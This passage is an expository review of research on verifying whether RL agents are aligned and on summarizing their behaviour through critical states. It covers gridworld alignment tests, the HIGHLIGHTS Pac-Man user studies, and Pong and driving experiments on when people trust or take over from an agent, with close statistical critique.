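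Brown and colleagues then compared the tests on random gridworlds that varied in size and number of features. For each combination, they generated 50 maps with random reward weights for the tester, and drew 50 more sets of weights to create robots with other objectives. They measured accuracy as the fraction of misaligned robots that failed the test. Aligned robots always pass, because they always give an optimal action.

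| Test | What the robot reveals | Questions | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward weights | Its weights | 1 | None |
| Trajectory preferences | Which of two trajectories it prefers | More than 1 (2 on the island) | None |
| Polytope-based | Its action in single states | Few, growing with the number of features | Some |
| Teaching-based | Its actions along trajectories | More than the polytope-based test | Rare |
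| Critical states | Its action in each state above the threshold | Most, growing with the size of the map | Depend on the threshold |

The critical-state test got longer as the map grew, even when the number of features stayed the same. A bigger island, for example, has more shoreline to test, even though the tester's values are no more complicated. The test's accuracy also depended heavily on the threshold. A low threshold gave fewer false passes but required many more questions, and a high one gave a short test that let through many more misaligned robots. Brown and colleagues chose 0.2 as a compromise. They had drawn the reward weights at a fixed length, which kept the action values within a known range. The test's main advantage is that it takes the least computation, since it needs only the tester's action values.

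The polytope-based test is short but fallible. Each half-space compares two whole futures, but one action shows only the first step of the robot's plan. A robot can take the right first step toward an outcome the tester doesn't want.

The experiment may also have understated how well critical states would work in a real test. Each misaligned robot was a perfect optimizer of the wrong reward, so once it had answered one shoreline question correctly, the other nine added no information. A neural network might handle nine shoreline cells correctly and drive into the water at the tenth. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of action questions can establish exact alignment for a robot that may act randomly, because it could always pass by luck. However, more questions make a lucky pass less likely. If each question has four possible actions and one right answer, a robot that picks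 at random passes a two-question test one time in 16, but a 20-question test less than once in a trillion. Redundant questions therefore help detect an erratic robot, even though they don't help detect a consistent one with the wrong goal.

### Testing for values nobody has written down

Most people can't state their values as reward weights, so Brown and colleagues also used a driving simulator to try a version of the test in which the tester only compares pairs of trajectories. An algorithm infers a distribution over her reward weights from these comparisons and turns some of the comparisons into questions for the robot. With simulated testers, the best tests classified every robot correctly. One of these tests needed only six questions, selected from 100 comparisons. Using more than 50 comparisons improved accuracy very little.

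Results were worse in a pilot study that used real preferences, supplied by the researchers. Accuracy peaked at 72 percent on a set of robots meant to be about half aligned. That figure is questionable because the researchers counted a robot as aligned if one trajectory looked reasonable to them, a procedure they call unjustified.

The algorithm used the value gap to exclude disagreements too small to count. It dropped every question where the estimated difference in value between the two trajectories was less than $\epsilon$, then used the half-spaces to determine which of the remaining questions were worth asking. With a very low $\epsilon$, the test failed many acceptable robots over trivial or noisy comparisons. With a high $\epsilon$, too few questions remained and the test passed bad robots. Accuracy in the pilot was best at an $\epsilon$ of about 1.

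### Learning the most from choices that are nearly tied

When a tester wants to learn the objective itself, the best choices to test can have very small value gaps. Brown and colleagues prove this for a tester who can build any environment and see the robot's whole policy in it. Suppose rewards are rescaled so that the worst state earns 0 per step and the best earns 1, and another state earns 0.6 by the tester's values. The robot can stay in that state or enter a lottery that sends it to the best state for good with some probability and otherwise to the worst. The tester can set this probability to 0.59 in one environment, where the robot should stay by the tester's values, and to 0.61 in another, where it should enter the lottery.

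A robot that does both must assign the state a value between 0.59 and 0.61. Two environments with a lottery like this in every state are enough to verify approximate alignment across all environments with the same states and rewards, even if the available actions and their effects differ. With a discount factor of 0.95, the wrong choice in this example loses at most 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 20, so a search for large value gaps would discard all of these questions.

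Real testers can't build such lotteries, but they can often choose where to watch a robot. Larian and colleagues prove that a single environment can leave the objective ambiguous even if an observer gets unlimited feedback about everything that could happen there. If no route on a map involves a trade-off between two features, the robot's behavior on that map can't show how it weighs them, so showing more critical states from the same map would not help.

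Their own method, HSCOT, first chooses environments that rule out different half-spaces, then picks examples within them. They tried it on two kinds of gridworld with 50 layouts each, holding back 10 of each kind for testing. Agents that learned a reward from the chosen examples had no loss on the held-back layouts of one kind and almost none on the other. Agents that learned from the same number of examples spread at random had larger losses on both. The experiment compared HSCOT only with random choice and used an algorithm as the learner, so it doesn't show how critical states would have done or whether people would learn as much from the same examples.

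An alignment test also covers only the requirements its designers included. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) studies when a system that meets the requirements it has seen will also meet unseen ones, and it cites the work of Brown and colleagues as a way to evaluate an agent with few queries. Its guarantees apply to requirements drawn from a specified population, but they don't establish whether that population captures what people want.

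### Why costly states still deserve attention

A defender of critical states could reply that a passenger may not care about the car's objective. She wants to know that the car brakes, because she could die if it doesn't. If it fails to brake, it makes no difference to her whether the objective left out passengers' safety or damage to the paintwork.

Suppose the observer in the earlier example thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the agent has learned nothing and picks between the two actions at random. When it takes the right action in one emergency, that chance falls to 2.6 percent, and after the right action in five emergencies it is below 0.2 percent. Emergencies therefore show her whether the agent can do its job, provided it has one of the plausible objectives. A merge shows her which objective the agent has, but a single merge gives her no evidence about its competence. Because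 she doesn't know the objective beforehand, she expects a competent agent to be as likely as a random one to choose either action.

A wrong action in an emergency would also be very informative. Its probability is about 1 in 22,000 under both A and B, so the observer would have to conclude that the agent is incompetent or wants something she hadn't considered. She rarely learns this from a critical state, because most agents that reach a demonstration will brake, but it is what she most needs to know about the ones that won't.

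A robot that can ask a person for help has to decide which states to ask about. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) picks the state where the robot's current best policy risks the greatest loss, given its uncertainty about the person's reward function. This risk can be zero even when the value gap is large. In an emergency, for example, the robot has no reason to ask if it would brake under every reward function it considers possible. The method looks for states where a mistake would lose a lot of value and the robot might actually make one.

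Even this measure can point to the wrong state. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a large potential loss from one state may come from a later decision, and that a question about that later decision would be more informative. For example, a car may be at risk from the moment it enters the highway because of what it will do at the exit, so the question should be about the exit.

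In simulations, however, *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) found that a robot learned people's preferences faster when it chose its questions by how bad its errors could be than when it chose them to reduce its uncertainty about the reward weights. The study measured success not only by how close the robot's weights were to the true ones but also by how well it then behaved. On the second measure, an error in the weights that never changes the robot's behavior doesn't count against it.

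In some tasks, the states where mistakes lose a lot of reward also happen to be the informative ones. In one of Larian and colleagues' gridworlds, stepping on lava has a weight of −8, far larger in magnitude than that of any other feature. When they spread the examples at random, emergency stops conveyed more about the reward than comparisons between pairs of trajectories. The stops clustered just before the robot entered the lava, while two randomly chosen trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it.

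## Building a summary and testing whether it helps people pick the better agent

An agent's behavior in an emergency is good evidence of its competence, so one way to test a summary of critical states is to see whether it helps people pick the better of two agents. Amir and Amir ran this test in 2018 with agents that play Pac-Man, using summaries made by their HIGHLIGHTS algorithm. They compare these summaries to sports scouts' videos of promising players. Those videos tend to show only successes, whereas a HIGHLIGHTS summary can also include an agent's blunders because the algorithm selects clips by how much is at stake.

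### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips

The algorithm runs the agent in a simulator and does the following in every state:

1. Add the state and the agent's action to a running record of the last $l$ states, dropping the oldest one if the record is full.
2. Compute the state's value gap (best minus worst) from the agent's own action values.
3. If the summary has fewer than $k$ critical states, add this one. If the summary is full, find the state in it with the smallest gap, and replace that state if the new gap is larger.
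4. After adding a state, let the agent play on for a fixed number of states, then save the running record as that state's clip.
5. Ignore all new candidates until a minimum interval has passed, so that clips don't overlap.

When the last simulation ends, the saved clips are the summary.

For Pac-Man, Amir and Amir ran 50 simulations and kept five clips of 40 states each. Each clip showed a critical state, the 29 states before it and the 10 after it. Critical states from the same game had to be at least 50 states apart, which left at least 10 states between clips. The clips therefore show more of the lead-up to a decision than of its consequences. If a mistake takes more than 10 states to hurt the agent, the clip doesn't show the damage.

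The algorithm judges each state as it comes up, without storing whole games. Amir and Amir chose this design because it needs less time and memory and an agent could collect its own summary while still learning. They say the algorithm would be easy to adapt to stored recordings.

### A run with room for two clips

A 12-state game with invented value gaps shows a drawback of judging states as they come up. The summary has room for two clips of three states each. Each clip ends one state after its critical state, and the minimum interval is three.

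| State | Value gap | What the algorithm does | Critical states kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Adds it, because the summary is empty | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 1, 2 | Ignores them, too soon after state 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | Adds it, because there is still room | 1, 4 |
| 5, 6 | 4, 2 | Ignores them, too soon after state 4 | 1, 4 |
| 7 | 6 | Replaces state 1, which has a gap of 3 | 4, 7 |
| 8, 9 | 20, 5 | Ignores them, too soon after state 7 | 4, 7 |
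| 10 | 2 | Rejects it, because both gaps in the summary are larger | 4, 7 |
| 11 | 15 | Replaces state 7, which has a gap of 6 | 4, 11 |
| 12 | 1 | Ignores it, too soon after state 11 | 4, 11 |

The finished summary shows states 3 to 5 and 10 to 12. State 8 has the largest gap in the game, but it came too soon after state 7 to count as a candidate. It was in the summary for a while as the last state of the clip around state 7, until the clip around state 11 replaced that one. A program that stored the whole game and ranked every state before choosing would have kept states 8 and 11.

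Something similar could happen in Pac-Man. A ghost usually closes in over several states, so the value gap probably rises gradually, and the algorithm may accept a state on the way up and then skip the peak. The clip will often still include the peak, because it runs for 10 more states, but the algorithm ranks the clip by the smaller gap, which makes it easier to replace. The problem is worst early on, when almost any state can get into the summary and block the ones that follow. Later, only states with large gaps get in, and over 50 games the agent will probably meet many similar dangers.

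### Avoiding five clips of the same thing

The states with the largest gaps may be very similar to each other. If all five come from ghosts chasing Pac-Man down a corridor, the viewer learns little from the last four clips. Amir and Amir therefore built a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, that changes step 3. It finds the state in the summary that is most similar to the new one and replaces it only if the new state's gap is larger. This requires a measure of how different two states are, such as the distance between their feature lists.

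Suppose a summary with room for two clips contains a chase with a gap of 20 and a chance to eat a power pellet with a gap of 6. (A power pellet lets Pac-Man eat ghosts for a short time.) The agent then encounters a second chase with a gap of 15. The basic algorithm replaces the power pellet clip with the second chase, because 15 is more than 6, and the viewer sees two chases. The variant compares the second chase with the first and rejects the second, because 15 is less than 20, so the power pellet clip stays.

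The variant can also reject a state that is unlike anything in the summary. Suppose Pac-Man next has a chance to eat a ghost, with a gap of 10, and by the distance measure this state is closer to the chase than to the power pellet. The variant rejects it because its gap is smaller than the chase's gap of 20, even though it differs from both clips and matters more than the power pellet. A new state must always have a larger gap than its nearest neighbor in the summary, however far away that neighbor is. Huber and colleagues describe the variant a little differently, as adding a state only if it differs enough from those already in the summary.

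Huang and colleagues avoided repetition by grouping states. They ran each of their driving policies for 10,000 timesteps and kept the most critical 10 percent of states. They sorted those 1,000 states into ten clusters with k-means++, a standard algorithm that puts each state in the cluster with the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats. They took the most critical state from each cluster and showed people these ten states per policy in their driving study.

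This procedure works on a stored recording, so it can't miss a state because of bad timing. It also guarantees that every state shown is in the top 10 percent. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV doesn't guarantee this, because a state with a small gap can stay in the summary as long as no similar state has a larger gap. That can help a viewer who wants to see a kind of situation that never reaches the top 10 percent.

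The two methods also differ in how they measure similarity between states. For HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a person has to choose the distance measure. Huang and colleagues used the output of the last hidden layer of the policy's own neural network to compare states, so two states are close together if the network processes them similarly. This saves work but could hide a failure. If a car's network has not learned to distinguish pedestrians from mailboxes, states with either may end up in the same cluster, and viewers would see only one of them.

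### Choosing a Pac-Man player

In the version of the game that Amir and Amir used, Pac-Man gets 10 points for an ordinary pellet, 50 for a power pellet and 200 for a ghost. Ghosts chase him 80 percent of the time and otherwise move at random. The three agents differed only in how long they had trained:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| 200 games | 2,262 |
| 400 games | 2,732 |
| 2,000 games | 3,826 |

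The 200-game and 400-game agents were the hardest pair to tell apart, with scores that differed by about 21 percent. The best agent scored 40 percent more than the 400-game agent. It scored 69 percent more than the 200-game agent, which made those two the easiest pair to tell apart.

Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and had to pass a quiz on the rules. They saw summaries of two agents side by side, with the scores hidden, and chose the agent they would like to play for them. Each correct choice earned them 10 cents. Each participant compared all three pairs of agents using each of three kinds of summary, for a total of nine choices.

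The first experiment, with 40 participants, compared HIGHLIGHTS with the first five clips of the agent's play and with five clips chosen at random. The first five clips represent what people would see if they watched the agent until they ran out of time.

Amir and Amir report the results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct choice are the number of correct choices divided by the number of wrong ones, and the odds ratio divides the odds with one kind of summary by the odds with another. HIGHLIGHTS had an odds ratio of 12.09 against the first clips and 2.38 against random clips. To put these in more familiar terms, if people chose correctly half the time with the alternative, they would do so about 92 percent of the time at an odds ratio of 12.09 and about 70 percent of the time at 2.38. (The paper prints a p-value of 0.001 for the comparison with random clips, but the chi-square of 6.93 beside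 it corresponds to about 0.008, which is still significant.)

The larger figure is partly due to how misleading the first clips were, especially for what should have been the easiest pair. Viewers of these clips often described the best agent's play as risky, and one predicted that its risky turns would end its game before its rival's. The clips didn't show that the agent could escape ghosts and reach the power pellets that let it eat them, whereas the HIGHLIGHTS clips did. The comparison with random clips is therefore a better test of whether the value gap is a good way to choose clips.

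In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips significantly on only one of the three pairs taken separately, the middle one (400 against 2,000 games). In the second experiment it did so on all three, and it did so again when Amir and Amir pooled the data from both experiments. They suggested that the first experiment found no significant difference on the hardest pair because the agents were too similar for any summary to help much, and none on the easiest because the agents were so different that random clips were enough. But the first experiment may have been too small to detect those two differences.

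The second experiment had 48 participants and replaced the first clips with diverse summaries from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. On the hardest pair, the odds of picking the better agent were 4.2 times as high with the diverse summaries as with the basic ones. The difference wasn't significant on the other two pairs. People did worse with the basic summaries on the hardest pair than they had in the first experiment, which might have made the diverse summaries look better than they were. But their advantage remained significant when Amir and Amir combined the data on basic summaries from both experiments.

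Participants also explained their choices. When they saw HIGHLIGHTS clips of the two easier pairs, they usually named something an agent could do, such as eating ghosts. For the hardest pair, they more often gave a general impression or mentioned how many pellets were gone from the maze. The number of missing pellets is a clue to the hidden score, but it also depends on how far into the game the clip was taken. A clip from late in a weak agent's game may show an emptier maze than one from early in a strong agent's game.

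In a second task, participants saw two summaries of the same agent and rated which was more helpful for judging it. In the first experiment they tended to prefer HIGHLIGHTS, but the preference was significant only for the best agent. Amir and Amir suggest that a weak agent has few skills to show, so its summaries look much the same however the clips are chosen. They also suggest that its action values are less accurate, so HIGHLIGHTS may choose worse clips for it. The second explanation is more worrying because it would make the summaries least useful for the agents that most need checking. Participants did not clearly prefer the diverse summaries to the basic ones, even though the diverse summaries helped people choose correctly on the hardest pair.

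### Confidence did not follow accuracy

After each choice, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The table compares how each kind of summary affected accuracy and confidence. "Higher" means significantly higher.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against first clips, experiment 1 | Higher on all pairs (odds ratio 12.09 overall) | Higher on the middle and easiest pairs |
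| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips, experiment 1 | Higher overall (2.38) | Higher on one pair, lower on another, no difference on the middle pair |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips, experiment 2 | Higher (3.06) | No difference |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips, experiment 2 | Higher (5.15) | Higher on the easiest pair only |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS, experiment 2 | Higher on the hardest pair only (4.2) | Higher on the hardest and easiest pairs |

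In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS raised confidence on one pair and lowered it on another, but the paper calls both pairs "low-difficulty", so it is unclear which was which.

The second experiment gives the clearest evidence of a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. People made more mistakes with random clips than with HIGHLIGHTS but were about equally confident. Someone who watches clips until she feels sure would probably stop at about the same point with either kind, and pick the worse agent more often if the clips were random. The diverse summaries also made people more confident on the easiest pair without making them significantly more accurate, although their accuracy on that pair may have had little room to improve.

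Confidence was somewhat related to accuracy. People were less confident with the misleading first clips on two of the three pairs, and the diverse summaries raised both accuracy and confidence on the hardest pair. But someone who measured only confidence would have missed the advantage of HIGHLIGHTS over random clips in the second experiment.

### When a clip shows the weaker agent getting caught

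People who had seen the diverse summaries often explained their choices on the hardest pair by mentioning a clip in which a ghost catches the 200-game agent. One wrote that this agent "gets caught by the ghosts at least once", so the other might be better. Others mentioned that the 400-game agent ate ghosts.

They chose correctly, but the clip is weaker evidence than it looks. Ghosts almost certainly catch the 400-game agent sometimes too, so a viewer needs to know how often each agent gets caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ghosts catch the weaker agent in 30 percent of its critical states and the stronger agent in 20 percent, and that each summary has five unrelated clips. A viewer then has about a 27 percent chance of seeing only the weaker agent get caught and about an 11 percent chance of seeing only the stronger one get caught. The rest of the time, she sees both or neither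 get caught, and this clue doesn't help her. When she sees only one agent get caught, choosing the other is correct about 71 percent of the time.

Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is, so that they don't give a single event too much or too little weight. A summary of states with large value gaps can't convey these likelihoods by itself, because it leaves out the ordinary play that would show how rare an event is.

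The odds ratio of 4.2 may also depend on that one clip. Different participants could see different random clips, but it appears that everyone saw the same HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, so all 48 reacted to the same catch. Testing more people would show more precisely how viewers respond to that pair of summaries, but it wouldn't show how often the algorithm produces a pair that points to the better agent. That would require running the algorithm many times and showing each set of clips to different people, since another 50 simulations might have produced clips in which only the 400-game agent gets caught.

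### What choosing between agents doesn't test

A participant could pick the 2,000-game agent every time just by seeing that it plays better than the other one. She wouldn't need to know whether 3,826 points is a good score or which situations usually end the agent's games. So her choice isn't evidence that she could decide whether to deploy the agent or when to take over from it.

All three agents also had the same objective, so viewers didn't have to work out what each one was trying to achieve. Each question had only two answers, so guessing would be right half the time. A viewer who notices that an agent lures ghosts toward a power pellet gets the same credit as one who picks the agent in the emptier maze.

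The two summaries in a pair may not show comparable situations. HIGHLIGHTS uses each agent's own games and action values to choose that agent's clips, so a viewer may have to compare one agent's escape from a ghost with another's approach to a power pellet. Two good agents may instead rate the same states as critical and act the same way in them, in which case a viewer would learn more from states where they act differently.

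### Later studies with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV

Huber and colleagues came closest to repeating the experiment. Their 133 participants also chose which of two Pac-Man agents should play for them, but each person saw only one kind of summary. The three agents were deep neural networks that learned from the game's raw pixels, and they differed in their rewards instead of their training time. One learned from the normal score, one got points only for power pellets, and one got the normal score but lost 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. The researchers judged each choice by the agents' average game scores.

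People who saw the diverse summaries picked the better agent significantly more often than those who saw randomly sampled clips. The researchers made ten sets of random clips and divided them among participants, so the result did not depend on a single random set. The diverse clips, however, came from a single 10,000-step recording of each agent.

Some summaries also included saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's decision. The maps didn't help people choose when added to the diverse summaries. They seemed to help when added to random clips, bringing performance close to that with the diverse summaries, but the improvement over random clips alone wasn't statistically significant. The advantage of choosing critical states may therefore depend on what else viewers see.

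These results make it less likely that the 2018 findings depended on one set of agents or on their computing action values as a simple weighted sum of seven features. But the later study tested only the diverse variant, in another version of the same game, and Ofra Amir worked on both studies. A test by an independent group on a different task would provide stronger support.

Nobody appears to have repeated the original experiment in 2025 or 2026. The most recent related test, *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos with summaries written by a language model. Ofra Amir is again a coauthor. The agents had to find a key and unlock a door in a small grid. One could see well ahead (93 percent success), one could see only nearby squares (77 percent), and one acted at random (0 percent).

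Each of the 192 participants saw a summary and had to decide which of three short videos showed the same agent. This tests whether people can recognize an agent from its summary, not whether they can judge how good it is. Participants did better than guessing with both kinds of summary, and the two kinds did not differ significantly on any of the three questions. An earlier version of the study, published in *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), gives odds ratios from 0.58 to 1.39 for these questions. With fewer than 200 people, differences of that size could be real and still not reach significance. Since neither version included random clips, the study also can't show whether choosing critical states helped.

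It did find another mismatch between confidence and accuracy. For the agent with the short field of view, people who had read the text were significantly more confident than those who had watched the video, but not significantly more accurate. In a separate task, 75.5 percent of participants preferred the text. Several said the text explained why the agent behaved as it did, whereas they had to interpret the video themselves.

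## Whether viewers know when to deploy an agent and when to take over

Choosing between two Pac-Man players is easier than deciding whether to ride in a self-driving car, or whether to take the wheel with a second or less to spare. Huang and colleagues argue that seeing the car's critical states should help a passenger make both decisions.

### Three kinds of error and three cases

The argument compares two sets of states: $C_\pi$, the states that the policy treats as critical, and $C_h$, the states that the person considers critical. Nobody has a list of the second set, and it may differ from one person to the next, so a program can't check whether the two match. The person has to do that herself by looking at the summary. She may find three kinds of error:

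- A missed critical state matters to her but not to the policy. For example, the car doesn't treat stopping at a red light as critical.
- A spurious critical state matters to the policy but not to her. The car might consider it critical to slow down when the vehicle ahead is still far away.
- A wrong-action critical state matters to both, but the policy takes the wrong action there.

Any of these three problems is a reason to decline the car. Huang and colleagues consider spurious critical states the least serious, but they take both missed and spurious ones as signs that the policy has failed to learn something fundamental about the task. They leave open whether a user should trust a policy that has spurious critical states but an excellent record. They suspect not, because it will probably fail in conditions that were absent from its training.

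A spurious state can also appear in the summary of a car that drives well. The option of steering into a crash barrier widens the value gap even on an empty road, so the summary could include an empty road.

If the passenger finds no obvious error and gets in, every state the car meets falls into one of three cases:

1. The state doesn't matter to her. She doesn't care which action the car takes, so she leaves it alone.
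2. The state matters to her and to the policy. She has seen and approved what the car does in such states, so she trusts it.
3. The state matters to her but not to the policy. The car doesn't know that its choice is important, so she takes over immediately.

Without the summary, she couldn't tell the second case from the third. Both look dangerous from the passenger seat, and she would be tempted to grab the wheel in both.

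Taking over in the third case makes most sense if training has pushed the policy to act randomly wherever the choice of action seems unimportant. When the vehicle ahead braked, such a car would brake only some of the time if it didn't rate the situation as critical. But a car that always takes its highest-valued action might brake every time, even if it valued braking only slightly more than the alternatives, and then she wouldn't need to take over.

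### What the viewer has to contribute

Huang and colleagues assume that the viewer is an expert at the task. They think this is likely for people who supervise self-driving cars or factory robots, but perhaps not for more complex tasks. A passenger who doesn't know that bridges freeze before the rest of the road won't notice if the summary leaves out an icy bridge, or worry when the car drives onto one.

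She also has to remember what she saw. Huang and colleagues describe a state in the third case as one she "forgot about" when she approved the policy. To notice before the ride that the summary showed no red light, she would have had to think of red lights unprompted. On the road, she sees the red light and only has to recall whether the summary showed anything like it. That is easier, but she has to do it before the car reaches the junction.

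The most demanding assumption is that the viewer can tell what it means when a state is not shown. *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (Huang, 2019) calls critical states a concise summary of a policy that acts partly at random, since the policy has no strong preference anywhere else. A viewer who saw every critical state could therefore infer that the policy has no strong preference in the remaining states. But in the driving study she would have seen only ten states, picked by clustering from the 1,000 most critical ones. A red light may be missing from the ten because the policy has no strong preference at red lights, which would be a reason to take over. It may also be missing because red lights ended up in the same cluster as another reason to stop, or because the car met none while the researchers were recording it, and neither of these is a reason to take over.

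Huang and colleagues say the main drawback of their approach is the burden it puts on the viewer. They suggest studying how people generalize from the states they see, then showing them extra states, critical or not, to correct their mistakes.

### How people reacted to each kind of error

The first study tested the argument with the video game Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth. A state is critical when the ball has almost reached the player's paddle, and hardly matters when the ball is moving toward the opponent.

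The 72 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, first looked at six states of the game and said which were critical. They agreed that only states 5 and 6 were. They then learned about a policy in one of six ways, with about 12 people per group if the groups were equal. Five groups saw a set of critical states built by hand for the study. One set was correct, one lacked a critical state, one contained a wrong action, one contained a mildly spurious state, and one contained a clearly spurious state. The sixth group saw no states and read only that "this policy wins in 95% of cases."

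Finally, participants looked at the six states again and said whether they would take over from the policy in each. They also rated on five-point scales whether they trusted the robot, whether they would deploy it and whether it needed their help.

Showing a wrong action had by far the strongest effect. People who saw one rated the robot significantly worse on all three scales than people who saw the correct set (p < 0.0001). They also took over more often in state 5 (p = 0.05) and state 3 (p < 0.01). State 3 is only weakly critical because the paddle still has plenty of time to reach the ball, so by the critical-states argument they had little reason to take over. Seeing a single mistake seems to have made people wary of the policy in general.

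Missed and spurious states did not reliably lower the ratings. People who saw these errors tended to take over more in states 5 and 6 than people who saw the correct set, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). If the argument is right, people who saw the set with the missed state should have taken over in state 5 but not in state 6. In state 5 the paddle has to move up at once, a situation missing from their set, while state 6 resembles one they had seen the policy handle. The paper does not report a test of that contrast.

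Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple. That may be right, but Pong should also be one of the easiest places to notice a missing critical state, because the correct set had only two. Gaps would be much easier to overlook in a summary of real driving.

A later experiment suggests that viewers don't become suspicious of what a summary leaves out. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) used an agent that had learned to reach a goal from one room of a four-room maze. Ten participants watched clips containing the agent's lowest-entropy states, all from games that began in that room. They then saw the agent start in a different room, from which it usually failed to reach the goal, and had to pick which of three videos showed what it would do next.

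Viewers of critical states picked the right video 14.6 percent of the time, and viewers of random clips 4 percent, when guessing would have given 33 percent. One of the wrong videos showed a policy that always succeeds, and Frost and colleagues noticed informally that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. In a separate task, viewers of critical states predicted whether the agent would succeed or fail with 64 percent accuracy, about the same as viewers of random clips (63 percent). The groups were small, and nobody asked them whether they would take over. But if they had reasoned as the case argument requires, they should have been wary of a room that never appeared in the summary.

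### When a takeover is worth its cost

The other awkward result from Pong is that people took over when they didn't need to. Almost half of those who had seen the correct set still took over in a critical state, although they had just watched the policy act correctly in similar ones. They tended to take over less than people who had read only the 95 percent figure, but according to the argument, they shouldn't have taken over at all.

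Their choice looks more reasonable once the cost of taking over comes into it. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, extend the Markov decision process with a person who can stop the agent at any step. She pays a cost $c$ and acts by her own policy for the next $h$ steps. If she doesn't expect to intervene again, a takeover in state $s$ is worthwhile when

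$$V^{\text{human},h}(s)-V^\pi(s)>c$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the reward to expect if the agent carries on, and $V^{\text{human},h}(s)$ is the reward to expect if she acts for $h$ steps and then hands back control.

In the example of the braking vehicle, braking was worth 19 and every other action −100. Suppose taking over subtracts 2 points and the passenger will certainly brake if she does so. If she thinks the car will fail to brake with probability $p$, taking over gains her $119p$ points on average before the subtraction, so it is worthwhile when $p$ exceeds 1.7 percent. On the empty road it is never worthwhile, because even the car's worst action there loses only 1 point.

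The calculation supports the advice to leave the car alone in states that don't matter. In the second case, the passenger should sit still only if the summary makes her more than 98 percent sure that the car will brake. A couple of pictures of a Pong paddle are unlikely to make anyone that sure. The Pong study mentions no penalty for taking over, so a participant with the slightest doubt had nothing to lose by saying she would take over. Her answer doesn't show whether she distrusted the policy or was just being careful.

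### The driving study

In their second study, Huang and colleagues used policies that had learned their task, which was to control the simulated highway car that could steer but not brake. Policy A, trained for 10,000 iterations, crashed once per 700 timesteps on average, while Policy B, trained for 3,000, crashed once per 640. The difference is only about 9 percent, but many of the crashes were unavoidable, and B failed in a few simple situations that A had learned to handle. Two of B's critical states were spurious, and on average its critical states showed easier situations than A's, which a careful viewer might take as a sign that B couldn't handle harder ones.

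The 60 participants each judged both policies. One group saw ten critical states from each policy, another saw a one-minute recording of each, and a third saw what each did in randomly chosen states. All participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to take over in nine query states, seven of which were critical. They also gave the ratings used for Pong and said how much they agreed that "This robot can handle all possible crucial scenarios". Those who had seen critical states were also asked whether they agreed with what the robot considered crucial.

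| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Takeovers, difference between A and B | Depended on what people had seen (interaction F(2,777) = 5.30, p = 0.005). Viewers of critical states took over more from B (p = 0.001), and the other two groups showed no significant difference |
| Takeovers from both policies together | Lowest among viewers of critical states (effect of what people had seen, F(2,57) = 5.57, p = 0.006) |
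| Trust rating, difference between A and B | Only a weak sign that it depended on what people had seen (F(2,57) = 2.37, p = 0.1) |
| Agreement with what the robot considers crucial | Higher for A (F(1,19) = 7.92, p = 0.01) |

This is the best evidence that critical states help people decide when to take over, because people who saw the recording or the random states did not treat the two policies differently. The agreement rating suggests that viewers also noticed something wrong with B's critical states.

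The takeover result may be weaker than its p-value suggests, however. The test counted 840 answers (60 people, two policies, seven states), while the trust test counted only 120. Someone who dislikes policy B will probably give it higher takeover ratings in all seven states, but the second number in F(2,777) indicates that the test treated those ratings as nearly independent. Averaging each person's seven answers for each policy before testing would have avoided this. The takeover result may therefore be clearer than the trust result partly because the test counted more answers, and people's choices about taking over may not have revealed much beyond their trust ratings.

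### Earned trust or overtrust

People who saw critical states were less inclined to take over from either policy, including the one with known failures. Huang and colleagues consider this a benefit of their method, which they say makes people trust a policy more and also helps them tell a good policy from a worse one. Whether the extra trust was deserved depends on the states in which people stopped taking over.

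Policy B fails in query states 5 and 7. A passenger with appropriate trust would take over from B there and leave it in control where it succeeds. For this study, though, Huang and colleagues defined appropriate trust as trusting A more than B, so a group could meet that definition and still let B crash in both states.

The main analysis can't rule this out, because it pools all seven critical query states. The table shows three ways people might have answered, with invented ratings from 1 (would not take over) to 5 (would take over). In all three, the average rating for A is 2.5.

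| How people respond to B | States 5 and 7, where B fails | Each of the other five states | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| They know where it fails | 4.25 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| They are a little more careful everywhere | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| They are careful in the wrong places | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

The pooled difference between A and B is 0.5 in every row, but only people in the first row have learned what they should learn according to the case argument. Huang and colleagues write that viewers of critical states "consistently" took over more from B, which fits the second row better than the first. They plot the answers for individual states but report a significance test only for the seven states combined.

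The extra trust may be justified. The Pong study showed that people take over far more often than they need to, so a summary that reduces takeovers may correct a real fault. Policy A deserved more trust in the two states where B fails, and fewer takeovers from B would also be an improvement in any state that B can handle. But if viewers of critical states were also less likely than the others to take over from B in states 5 and 7, the summary made them complacent where it was most dangerous. To distinguish justified trust from complacency, a study would have to count takeovers separately in the states where the policy fails and in those it can handle. A good summary would reduce takeovers only in the states the policy can handle.

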